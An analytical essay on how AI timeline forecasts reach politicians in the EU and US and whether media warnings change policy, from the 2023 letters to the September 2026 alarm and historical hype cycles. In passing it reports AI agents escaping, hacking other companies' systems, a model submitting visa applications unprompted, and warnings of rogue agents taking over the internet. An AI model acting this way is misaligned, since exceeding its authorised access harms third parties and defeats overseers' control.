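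Local officials don't control chip exports or negotiate with China, so the views of national politicians matter more for most proposals about superintelligence. There is little survey evidence on what national legislators, their staff and civil servants in the United States, Britain and the European Union believe about AI timelines. Hatz and colleagues write that earlier surveys of elite groups tended to cover risks and opportunities, particularly for business or research.

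National politicians are also hard to survey well. If 20 percent of the 535 members of the US Congress answered an anonymous poll, those 107 replies would have a margin of error of about 8.5 points, even after allowing for how small Congress is. The members most interested in AI would probably be the most likely to reply, and some would hand the questionnaire to an assistant.

The remaining evidence is politicians' public statements, which they make for a purpose and which may not show what they believe. A minister who says that AGI is two years away may believe it, or may want money for a new computing center.

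### How "some expect" became "we expect"

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has given one of the clearest AI timelines of any senior politician. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025), given in Paris on February 11, she attributed the forecast to other people, saying that "some expect" models to approach human reasoning within a year.

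Three months later, the Commission had adopted the forecast. In her 2025 speech at the Annual EU Budget Conference, President von der Leyen said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought" AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. She added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year."

Both speeches point to about 2026, but neither gives a probability or explains how to tell whether AI has "approached" human reasoning. The Italian news site L'Indipendente then strengthened the claim in *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), quoting von der Leyen as saying that AI would *reach* human reasoning ability.

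The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission for the documents behind the statement. L'Indipendente reports that the Commission replied after about three months, citing its staff's professional knowledge and the scientific literature. It named four experts: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning professor at the University of Montreal.

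Three of the four people ran companies that profit from high expectations of AI. The National (2025) listed only those three when it covered the ICCL's accusation that von der Leyen had relied on claims motivated by profit. Leaving out Bengio, the fourth, makes the Commission seem to have relied more on marketing than it did.

The disclosure may not show who persuaded von der Leyen either. RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT* reports that ChatGPT generated at least one link in the Commission's response. If an official used ChatGPT to look for sources for that response, the list would show what the Commission could find months later to support the statement, rather than what von der Leyen's speechwriters had read in May.

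Science|Business reports that another commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, who oversees research for the EU, appeared to draw on a discredited study when she claimed that AI boosts patents. The Commission pointed to a feature article in *Nature*, but the article doesn't mention AI's effect on patents.

In November 2025, more than 70 scientists asked von der Leyen to retract her statement, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was saying only that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested, not predicting human-level AI the next year. That is a much weaker claim than the one in the speech, although the word "approach" allows that reading.

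The forecast has held up better than the scientists' letter. On any ordinary reading, AI approached human reasoning in 2026, and progress was faster than many experts with no commercial stake had forecast. This doesn't show that the Commission had good grounds for its confidence in May 2025, because an official can repeat an executive's prediction without checking it and still turn out to be right.

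It is harder to show that the forecast changed any policy. Von der Leyen used it to argue for a more flexible budget, because the EU commits 90 percent of its current one in advance. Her argument would hold without the forecast, as long as nobody can predict technology seven years ahead, and she made the same point about floods and heatwaves in that passage.

*AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) argues that such speculation does real harm. It points out that the Commission's AI Continent plan expects the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence", and that the EU wants to triple its data center capacity within five to seven years. Kris Shrishak works for the ICCL and signed the scientists' letter. Talk of AGI had clearly entered an official plan, but the EU also wants data centers to depend less on American companies,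 and might have set the same target without mentioning AGI.

### JD Vance reads *AI 2027*

US Vice President JD Vance said in a May 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*. Axios' *First look* (2026) also reports that he read it. Douthat had earlier interviewed Kokotajlo. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

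People who follow AI policy disagreed about what this answer meant. Pessimists thought the scenario had failed, since Vance had read a story about AI wiping out humanity and still worried about falling behind China. Optimists were encouraged that a vice president would even discuss a pause, when officials in Washington usually respond to new technology by saying that America must lead.

The timing supports the optimists on one point, since *AI 2027* can't have given Vance the idea of racing. In February 2025, two months before the scenario came out, he told delegates in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, according to a speech quoted by the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank. The scenario may have added a reason to worry about losing control. It is less clear that Vance accepted its dates, because a person can read a scenario with interest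 and still think it is 20 years too early.

Vance's later actions don't settle the question. In 2026 he held a conference call with the heads of leading technology companies, which TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* describes as an improvised AI safety summit. Anthropic's Mythos model prompted the call by finding and exploiting security flaws on its own. That would have been a good reason to make the call even for an official who had never heard a forecast of superintelligence.

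According to Gary Marcus's *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, a second Trump administration official, senior White House policy adviser Sriram Krishnan, was angry and felt misled when one of *AI 2027*'s authors moved its date back. Marcus had criticized the scenario from the start, and the description of Krishnan's mood is Marcus's own.

Still, Krishnan's reaction suggests that misreading a forecast can damage its authors' credibility. Kokotajlo and his colleagues had published medians later than 2027 from the beginning, but an official who remembered only the title would think they had gone back on their forecast. Such an official might then have ignored them in 2026, when they moved their forecasts earlier again.

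### Joe Biden watches *Mission: Impossible*

President Biden signed a broad executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. That day, Boak and O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press in *Biden signing new AI order* that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* while relaxing at Camp David. The film's villain is a rogue AI called "the Entity", which sinks a submarine and kills its crew in the opening minutes. Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, watched it with him and said that if the president hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

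Reed's "if" implies that Biden was already concerned about AI when he saw the Tom Cruise film. The dates are consistent with this, since Biden met civil society advocates about AI in San Francisco in June 2023, before the film opened in July. Reed did not say that the film led to the AI order, although the story is easy to retell that way and has a famous precedent in Ronald Reagan's viewing of *WarGames*.

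Boak and O'Brien list many other influences. Biden's science advisers devoted two meetings to AI, and the Cabinet discussed it at two more. Biden questioned technology executives and heard from a Nobel Prize-winning physicist about how AI could help explain the origins of the universe. He saw fake images of himself and his dog, and heard that three seconds of someone's voice is enough to fake a conversation.

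According to Boak and O'Brien, the possibility of false images and sounds led Biden to prioritize labels and watermarks for AI-generated content, and the order directed the Commerce Department to issue guidance on them. No similar evidence links the film to a particular provision. The order did require leading developers to share safety test results, which might help against something like the film's Entity but would also help against more ordinary dangers.

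Biden's stated view of timing was about how fast AI was advancing, not when AGI would arrive. His chief of staff, Jeff Zients, recalled being told that "we can't move at a normal government pace" and that they had to keep up with the technology. An anonymous official said the order's deadlines ran from 90 to 365 days, with the safety and security tasks due first. A president could conclude from AI's progress over the previous year that the government had to move quickly, without forecasting superintelligence.

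### How forecasts reach officials

Company leaders have the best-documented access to policymakers. The Commission named three of them as a basis for its forecast, Biden questioned others, and Vance called them together. According to Hürriyet Daily News, von der Leyen met Amodei and other technology leaders at the G7 summit in Evian in June 2026, after American authorities had forced Anthropic to block access to its latest models. Executives can share their timelines at such meetings, but news reports rarely reveal whether anyone discussed them.

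Former insiders know the companies from within but no longer speak for them, which may make their warnings more believable to an official who distrusts executives. The strongest example is Vance's mention of *AI 2027*, since its author, Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. The insider and media routes overlap here, because Vance mentioned the scenario to a newspaper columnist who had interviewed Kokotajlo. We therefore can't tell from this case how much of the scenario's influence came from the text and how much from the coverage.

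Less is known about what staff tell politicians in private. Anthis and colleagues note that Stanford University has run a yearly "Congressional Boot Camp on AI" for aides and policy analysts since 2022. Such a course could spread one lecturer's timeline to dozens of congressional offices or teach aides to distrust all timelines, and an attendance list wouldn't show which had happened. The Commission's reference to its staff's "professional knowledge" is similarly hard to check.

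Advocacy groups' influence is easier to trace when officials quote them. In her September 2023 address to the European Parliament, von der Leyen quoted a statement, organized by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement doesn't say when that risk might arise, so it could have influenced how dangerous she thought AI was without affecting her timeline. Groups that worry about other harms also meet with officials. The American Civil Liberties Union, for example, urged the Biden White House to hold technology companies accountable.

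Constituents mostly tell politicians what they care about, not when AGI will arrive. In an interview with ChinaTalk before the November 2026 midterm elections, the policy analyst Anton Leicht said that many American policymakers in both parties were "still hiding". Leicht expected them to wait for post-election polls on how much voters had cared about AI. If that is right, a politician could privately expect superintelligence by 2030 and say nothing until voters seemed interested.

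Evidence of influence is weakest for popular books. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sold well, but sales figures don't show which officials read it, and the book gives no date for them to adopt. News coverage surely reaches more officials than any book, but that makes its influence harder to trace. A senator who sees 50 articles about AI in a month probably couldn't say which of them made AGI seem closer.

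### The same date, opposite policies

A hypothetical official expects superintelligence in 2029 and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of an AI that America builds at full speed. The official also believes that if America paused, there is an 80 percent chance that China would carry on, and that half the time this would end in disaster. By these estimates, pausing carries a 40 percent risk of disaster and racing a 10 percent risk, so the official wants to race.

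The other official puts the chance of losing control at 40 percent and thinks the chance of China carrying on could fall to 20 percent with inspections, which makes the risk from pausing only 10 percent. The two officials agree about the date but disagree about whether anyone can control the AI and whether China would keep an agreement.

Moving the date to 2045 wouldn't by itself change either calculation. It could matter indirectly by giving researchers longer to learn how to control AI and diplomats longer to negotiate inspections. A short timeline makes both officials feel rushed but doesn't determine which course they should take.

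The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposal would delay superintelligence by slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more transparent, and spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios. The Trump administration's public position has been to race. When it launched its AI plan in July 2025, the president's AI adviser, David Sacks, said that "the consequences of losing the race are unthinkable" (Fortune, 2025). Trump said at the same event that America had started the AI race and was going to win it.

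The administration had already removed some obstacles to faster AI development. The National Institute for Public Policy reports that in May 2025 the Commerce Department rescinded a Biden-era rule on AI chip exports two days before it was due to take effect, arguing that the rule would have stifled American innovation.

Policymakers can want to win an AI race without believing that timelines are short. American policymakers have talked for a decade about staying ahead of China in a series of technologies, most of them unrelated to superintelligence. In 2026 Vance, apparently describing Trump's view, told reporters that AI would be important for the economy and the military, according to The Dialog, a Catholic newspaper. Both reasons apply to AI that already exists. Vance also acknowledged that AI had "some downsides" and said the administration was trying to balance safety against innovation.

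Chinese officials have competed on AI while calling for joint rules. According to the National Institute for Public Policy, Premier Li Qiang opened a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 with an action plan for global AI governance and a proposal for a new international body. China and the United States had both signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023. The declaration warned that the most advanced models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and listed unintended problems of control among the risks.

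China's signature does little to resolve Vance's doubt about whether it would join a pause. By signing, Beijing formally acknowledged the danger of losing control, but the declaration commits nobody to slowing down. A country behind in a race also has a selfish reason to recommend joint rules, and an American official could agree with the whole declaration and still expect China to cheat. It would be much better evidence if China were willing to let foreign inspectors into its data centers.

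## Do bursts of media attention move policy?

Sudden attention to AI has brought hearings, summits and voluntary agreements within weeks or months, but hardly any new binding law. Governments have occasionally forced an AI company to act at short notice. In the clearest cases, they used existing powers and were worried about privacy or cybersecurity, not about when superintelligence would arrive.

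### Three accounts of attention and policy

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon asked why governments suddenly take up an idea after ignoring it for years. He interviewed people in and around the US government who worked on health and transportation, and concluded that three things have to be true at the same time. People in power have to notice a problem, often because of a disaster or a shocking statistic. Specialists need to have a proposal ready, which they may have spent years refining. The politics also have to be favorable, for example after an election. Kingdon called the brief period when all three are true a policy window.

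Suppose a senator has spent two years promoting a bill to license powerful AI. A viral warning may get colleagues to notice the problem, but the bill will still fail if the majority party opposes it. If nobody has written a bill when the warning comes, people may lose interest before anyone finishes one.

Only about a quarter of Kingdon's interviewees treated the media as important, while more than four-fifths treated interest groups as important. One reason Kingdon gives is that reporters cover a story intensely for a short time and then drop it, while legislation takes much longer.

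*Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, examines why policies stay much the same for decades and then change abruptly. A small group of officials, companies and experts can run a policy area while few people pay attention, and the area's good public image helps them. Once that image turns bad, critics take the issue to other committees, courts and state governments, and each success attracts more critics. Their best-known example is American nuclear power, which had very favorable press coverage in the 1950s and a small group of protectors in Washington. Coverage then turned critical, regulation tightened, and after 1978 utilities stopped ordering reactors for decades, though rising costs also discouraged them.

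Baumgartner and Jones add that a burst of attention can have lasting effects, because the agencies governments set up during it usually outlast the public's interest.

In *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power* (2006), Stefaan Walgrave and Peter Van Aelst reviewed studies of how much news coverage influences politicians' priorities. Some had found a strong influence and others almost none. Walgrave and Van Aelst argued that the effect depends on the issue, the type of coverage and the political situation. Media have more influence on symbolic acts, such as speeches and parliamentary questions, than on laws and budgets. They have less influence during election campaigns, when parties prefer to talk about subjects they have already chosen. Opposition politicians have more reason than governing ones to take up alarming news.

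If these accounts are right about AI, a viral warning will quickly produce statements, mainly from opposition politicians, but laws will follow only if someone has already drafted them and has the votes to pass them.

### Counting mentions and counting laws

Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics, tracks how often AI comes up in the records of national legislatures. The 2025 edition counted 1,889 mentions across 75 countries in 2024. That was 21 percent more than the 1,557 in 2023 and about nine times as many as in 2016.

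Figures from different editions can't be compared directly. The 2024 edition gave 2,175 mentions for 2023 and the next edition gave 1,889 for 2024, which suggests a 13 percent fall, but the consistent series shows a rise. The count also treats a remark about chatbots in schools the same as a debate on superintelligence. Because the number was already growing before ChatGPT, a yearly total can't show whether any particular warning had an effect.

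Little of this attention ends in legislation. According to the AI Index, members of the US Congress proposed 181 AI-related bills in 2023, up from 88 in 2022, but Congress passed almost none of them. US states passed 49 AI-related laws in 2023 and 131 in 2024. Many of those laws dealt with subjects such as sexual deepfakes, which legislators can outlaw without having a view on when AGI will arrive.

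In 2026, Congress was still proposing far more AI bills than it passed. On September 14, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reported that members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow. Three days later, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. One of them would have made developers of advanced AI report incidents and accept outside audits. House committees had therefore been working on AI for months before September's warnings, and it was already normal for bills to wait for a floor vote.

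### What did the letters of 2023 change?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. On May 30, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed. Neither text gave a date for AGI.

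No government imposed the pause, and no leading company adopted it. Governments did a great deal about AI that year, but the table shows why the letters can't be credited with all of it.

| Government step | Date in 2023 | What was already under way |
|---|---|---|
| UK white paper on regulating AI | March 29 | The government had outlined its approach in July 2022 |
| US Senate hearing with Sam Altman | May 16 | No public plan before ChatGPT |
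| European Parliament's vote on the AI Act, then a final deal | June and December | The European Commission had proposed the law in April 2021 |
| President Biden's executive order | October 30 | The White House had published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022, and a federal agency had released a guide to managing AI risks in January 2023 |
| AI safety summit at Bletchley Park | November 1–2 | No public plan before ChatGPT |

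The UK white paper came out a week after the pause letter, which is too soon for the letter to have caused it. The EU's AI Act had been proposed two years earlier, but the year's events led the European Parliament to add duties for the general-purpose models behind chatbots. ChatGPT's success is a more obvious reason for that addition than either letter, since hundreds of millions of people were using a type of system that the original proposal had hardly covered.

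The Senate hearing shows that a warning can get attention but be taken to mean something else. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired it, read out Altman's old claim that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman might have had the effect on jobs in mind. Researchers counting hearings would record this one as attention to advanced AI, even though Blumenthal had reinterpreted a warning about extinction as one about unemployment.

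The Bletchley summit is the best candidate for a case in which media attention moved policy. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced it on June 7, eight days after the extinction statement, and it focused on the most advanced models. But Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on May 24, and in April the British government had announced £100 million for a team to work on such models. The same executives visited Downing Street and signed the statement within a week, so we can't tell from the dates whether Sunak responded to the publicity or to the meeting.

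Much of the U.S. action on AI in 2023 and 2024 did not last. Trump rescinded Biden's order soon after returning to office, according to *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. In 2024, a bipartisan Senate group recommended that the country spend at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and making it safer, but little came of the recommendation.

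Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes around the time of the summit, and both survive under new names. The American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In December 2026, members of Congress proposed giving CAISI power over how fast companies develop AI. CAISI is the sort of legacy Baumgartner and Jones describe, and it may prove to be the most important American result of 2023.

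### September 2026

In a resignation post on September 8 that drew well over 100 million views, Jacob Coxon claimed that the people who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and gave up equity in the company by leaving.

Two people who still worked at Anthropic agreed in public. Samuel Marks wrote that human extinction could happen "in the next few years". Evan Hubinger put the probability at more than 10 percent within the next decade, according to BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026), a Reuters report. Coxon's "could" is consistent with almost any probability. Only Hubinger gave a number, and his estimate still leaves room for a nearly 90 percent chance of no extinction by 2036.

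Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action, most of them Democrats. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, said Washington needed to wake up. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session of Congress. Senator Ruben Gallego, another Arizona Democrat, proposed a select committee on AI.

A politician can support a response to a warning while rejecting the forecast in it. A senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. This Democrat still liked the idea of a select committee, because its staff would do the work of learning about AI.

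On Saturday, September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that companies should slow the growth of AI's capabilities enough for safety work to keep up, and said rogue AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet in as little as six months. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk endorsed the essay an hour after it appeared and Sam Altman within two and a half hours. That evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called it the right direction but said the details needed work.

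This all happened at the end of a congressional term, when the House had four working days left before the November 3 election. Republican leaders gave no sign that they would use those days to regulate advanced AI. Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that Speaker Mike Johnson said he wanted a "partnership" with the companies. On September 14, Trump dismissed the campaign to limit AI as a "conspiracy".

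David Sacks, who had been Trump's AI adviser, challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily. If they did not, Sacks wrote, people would know that the essay was an attempt to shape regulation in the companies' favor or "an election-season psyop". This is a fair test of sincerity but a demanding one, because Amodei had argued that American companies could safely slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed, and a company that slows down alone would also fall behind its American rivals.

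By September 16, only eight days after Coxon's post, experts feared that the chance to regulate was closing as the election approached, according to Gonzalez (2026) in *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown*.

### What happened by December

The Senate came closest to a new law that month. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would have given AI companies a duty of care, let the government block dangerous models, and overridden state AI laws. OpenAI supported the talks most, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups worried that the talks would let the industry police itself.

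By September 29, the talks had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, quote the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, saying that the two parties had not agreed on a bill. The committee could not vote before the election and would have to vote in the short session afterward. Cruz and the Democratic negotiator, Amy Klobuchar, both wanted a bill, so the talks did not stall for lack of attention.

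The White House acted instead. On the day news of the standstill came out, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies announced a voluntary agreement. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the companies agreed to use independent auditors and to try to stop their AI from hacking into systems. Trump called the document "almost like a constitution", but *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and self-police.

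On October 4, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its leaders include the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. The task force adopted its charter on October 15, giving itself until mid-February 2027, or 120 days, to work out how the government should handle AI. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), it ordered a report on AI risks and began setting up a system for companies to report incidents, but discussed no new laws or rules.

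*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the task force and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) added to the agreement in early December. Each company is to form a safety monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and publish a plan for technical controls by December 31. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. But the promises are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could hire an auditor on time and still release its next two models before receiving the first audit.

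Meanwhile, Democrats were preparing to take control of Congress. On October 7, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out six principles for laws and executive action on catastrophic AI risks (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*). Democrats then won both houses in November. By December 4, Congress had three serious proposals on advanced AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

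| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent organizations | Independent organizations |
| Power over releases | The Commerce Secretary can block a model | Companies need approval before releasing a model | The government can block a dangerous model |
| Distinctive feature | Limits on how fast capabilities grow | A full licensing system | No binding federal safety standards |
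| Backing | Both parties | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat |

All three are stricter than the September draft in one respect, because they would leave stronger state laws in place. The SAFE AI Act also directly addresses the subject of Amodei's essay. It would let CAISI limit how fast AI capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research, which could amount to a ban on fully automating that research.

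Hashim and colleagues consider time the draft's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could halt a model in an emergency almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Trump signed the draft into law on the new Congress's first day, in early January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028. Amodei warned about what could happen by March 2027, and many of the AI Futures Project's forecasts also fall before then-pending measures would begin. Anyone who believes those dates would therefore have to rely on the emergency power.

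The international response has been weaker. Singapore proposed a United Nations framework convention on AI safety in September, according to The Straits Times, and Altman called for an agreement between Washington and Beijing. Framework conventions tend to work slowly. Governments adopted the UN's climate convention in 1992 and agreed on binding emission targets only in 1997. The 2023 summit at least produced a declaration that both the United States and China signed. In September 2026, Berkowitz saw no sign that China's AI companies were changing their views as the American companies had.

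### Warnings, incidents, data centers or the election?

Coxon's post came three weeks before the White House agreement, but at least three other pressures were building at the same time. The subject of each government action is some evidence of its cause.

OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, and the White House agreement includes a promise about such hacking. The Super Intelligence Force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. None of these steps depends on a prediction of when superintelligence will arrive. Even if Coxon had stayed at Anthropic and said nothing, a government worried about hacking would have had good reason to ask for them.

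Amodei's essay also relied on the incidents. *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (Day, 2026) quotes its argument that OpenAI's escaped agents did little damage, but that more capable agents with similar faults could have been catastrophic. Amodei also wrote of changing position "over the last few months", and Altman said OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. The essay was partly a response to events well before Coxon resigned.

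**Data centers.** The AI bill that did pass the House that month was about electricity. The Associated Press reported that members voted on September 16 to make state regulators consider charging data centers the full cost of the new power they need. Voters in many districts had been complaining about their electricity bills since the start of the year. Extinction risk got far more publicity that week, but representatives who voted for the electricity bill could tell constituents they had responded to those complaints.

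The election campaign gave Democrats a reason to speak about AI but left Congress little time to act. Several Democrats told Solender that they would deal with AI in 2027 if they won, and the December bills are consistent with that plan. Some of the ideas were older than the warnings. Senator Bernie Sanders was already pushing for a pause and a ban on superintelligence on September 3, five days before Coxon's post, and Trahan's FRONTIER Act revises an earlier bill. As Kingdon would expect, politicians used the alarm to promote proposals they already had.

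The warnings probably sped up the political response. OpenAI's escaped agents had been in the news since July, but Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation into the company's AI hacking another firm only in the week of Coxon's post. The timing may be a coincidence, or the post may have made an old incident urgent. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator and former technology executive, told the Associated Press that "we never do anything until we have a holy heck moment".

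The earlier resignations of Jan Leike and Mrinank Sharma offer a rough comparison, since neither set off anything similar in Congress. By September 2026, agents had escaped, data centers had become unpopular and an election was eight weeks away. This contrast supports Walgrave and Van Aelst's view that media influence depends on circumstances. But Coxon's post also had a far larger audience than Leike's or Sharma's, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the circumstances from that of audience size.

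In September 2026, many candidates took up the warnings immediately, even though it was election season. In their review, Walgrave and Van Aelst expected campaigns to weaken the media's influence on politicians, because parties stick to subjects they have chosen in advance. One explanation for the difference is that AI was already a campaign subject because of data centers and jobs, so candidates could mention the warnings without changing their plans.

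Incidents alone don't easily explain the White House's change of direction, though nobody can say what would have happened without the warnings. Trump called the push for limits a conspiracy on September 14 and signed an agreement with the same companies on September 29. No new incident of comparable size became known between those dates. Public pressure is a plausible reason for the change. Reuters pointed to its own mid-September poll, in which 73 percent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. The companies may also have wanted the agreement, since it committed them to little that Amodei and Altman had not already offered.

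### The models that Washington blocked

Most model releases draw no formal government response. The exceptions show what officials do when a product alarms them more than a prediction does.

In early June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary 30-day review of new models with strong hacking abilities. The order gave the government no authority to stop a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). By June 13, the government had instead used export controls to stop two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. Anthropic disabled both for all its customers, according to DiMolfetta's *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (2026).

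Officials began easing the restrictions two weeks later, when they let Anthropic supply Mythos to some trusted American firms (South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, 2026). By July 1, the White House had cleared both models after a cybersecurity review (Ticong, *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review*, 2026). Hendrix saw the episode as further evidence that the country needed a more stable system of regulation (*The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, 2026).

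The June order was far stronger than anything that followed Coxon's post, although the post was much better known. Export controls were available because Congress had created them long before, for other purposes. A president who wanted to slow the development of superintelligence had no law that was as easy to use.

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on March 31, 2023, nine days after the pause letter, and allowed it back about four weeks later. The timing alone doesn't show that the letter prompted the block, because the authority was enforcing privacy law and the letter had asked labs to stop training new models, not to ban existing ones. Italy also blocked DeepSeek's chatbot over privacy in January 2025, days after the company's R1 model became world news.

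The table lists these cases alongside the public warnings and pairs each event with a government response that followed it. The timing alone doesn't prove that the event caused the response.

| Event | Response | Binding? | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT spreads, early 2023 | Italy blocks it over privacy | Yes | Lifted within about a month |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Britain announces a summit | No | Declaration and safety institutes |
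| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | US export controls | Yes | Lifted within three weeks |
| Coxon and Amodei, September 2026 | White House agreement with AI companies | No | Deadlines from December 2026 |

The binding measures came quickly because an agency already had the power to act, and they were brief because the company could fix the specific problem or satisfy a review. Officials have no equivalent problem to fix when the warning is about superintelligence by 2030. Voluntary measures were easier to agree on and have lasted longer, partly because they require less.

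### Laws that passed without a panic

Two of the most important laws on advanced AI passed outside bursts of media attention. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, more than three years after the Commission proposed it and over a year after the letters. In September 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. No warning on the scale of Coxon's came before it. Newsom had vetoed a tougher bill a year earlier and asked a group of experts for advice, and the new law drew on their report.

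Attention can still influence laws. ChatGPT changed what the AI Act covers, and California's legislators might never have written a bill about catastrophic risks if nobody had been warning about them. But in both the EU and California, supporters had a text to work on and enough votes to pass it, so they could continue after the headlines stopped. Congress still had no agreed text in September 2026, despite the headlines.

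In January 2027, Congress will have three texts and new leaders who say they want to act. Any law will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses, and only the SAFE AI Act had a Republican supporter in early December. In September, Senator Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, gave the Associated Press a reason for low expectations, pointing out that Congress had not managed to pass a budget.

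## How does this compare with earlier waves of technology hype?

Journalists have reported several times since the 1950s that thinking machines were coming, and nearly all the dates they reported passed without one. That record is a reason to examine a new date carefully, but it doesn't show that the date is wrong. For the older cases, we also know what governments did and whether it mattered that the forecast failed.

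### The perceptron and the Lighthill report

On July 8, 1958, the New York Times reported that the US Navy had unveiled the beginnings of a computer that it expected to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The device was the perceptron, a simple artificial neural network designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. In the demonstration, an IBM computer running Rosenblatt's method learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right after about 50 tries. The Navy expected that a machine that could read and write would take about a year to finish and cost $100,000.

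The Navy kept paying for the research, and Rosenblatt's team built a machine that could recognize letters and simple shapes. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits on what the simplest networks could compute, and the approach soon lost most of its funding. Yet today's chatbots use the same basic idea, a network that learns from examples by adjusting the strength of its connections. The Navy's claims were premature, but someone who dismissed neural networks in 1975 because of them would have misjudged what the technology could eventually do.

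In Britain, the Science Research Council asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to assess AI. Lighthill's 1973 report concluded that no part of the field had had the major impact its researchers had promised. Methods that worked on toy problems failed on large ones because the number of possibilities to check grew explosively. The BBC televised a debate between Lighthill and three supporters of the field. The government then ended support for AI research at all but two universities, according to a history quoted by Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed past AI forecasts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

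### The automation scare of the 1960s

Time magazine ran an article called "The Automation Jobless" in February 1961, a year in which US unemployment averaged 6.7 percent. A year later President Kennedy said that keeping full employment while automation replaced workers was "the major domestic challenge, really, of the sixties". In March 1964 a group that included the Nobel laureate Linus Pauling sent President Johnson a memorandum, *The Triple Revolution*. It predicted that automated machines would need less and less human labor, and called for a guaranteed income.

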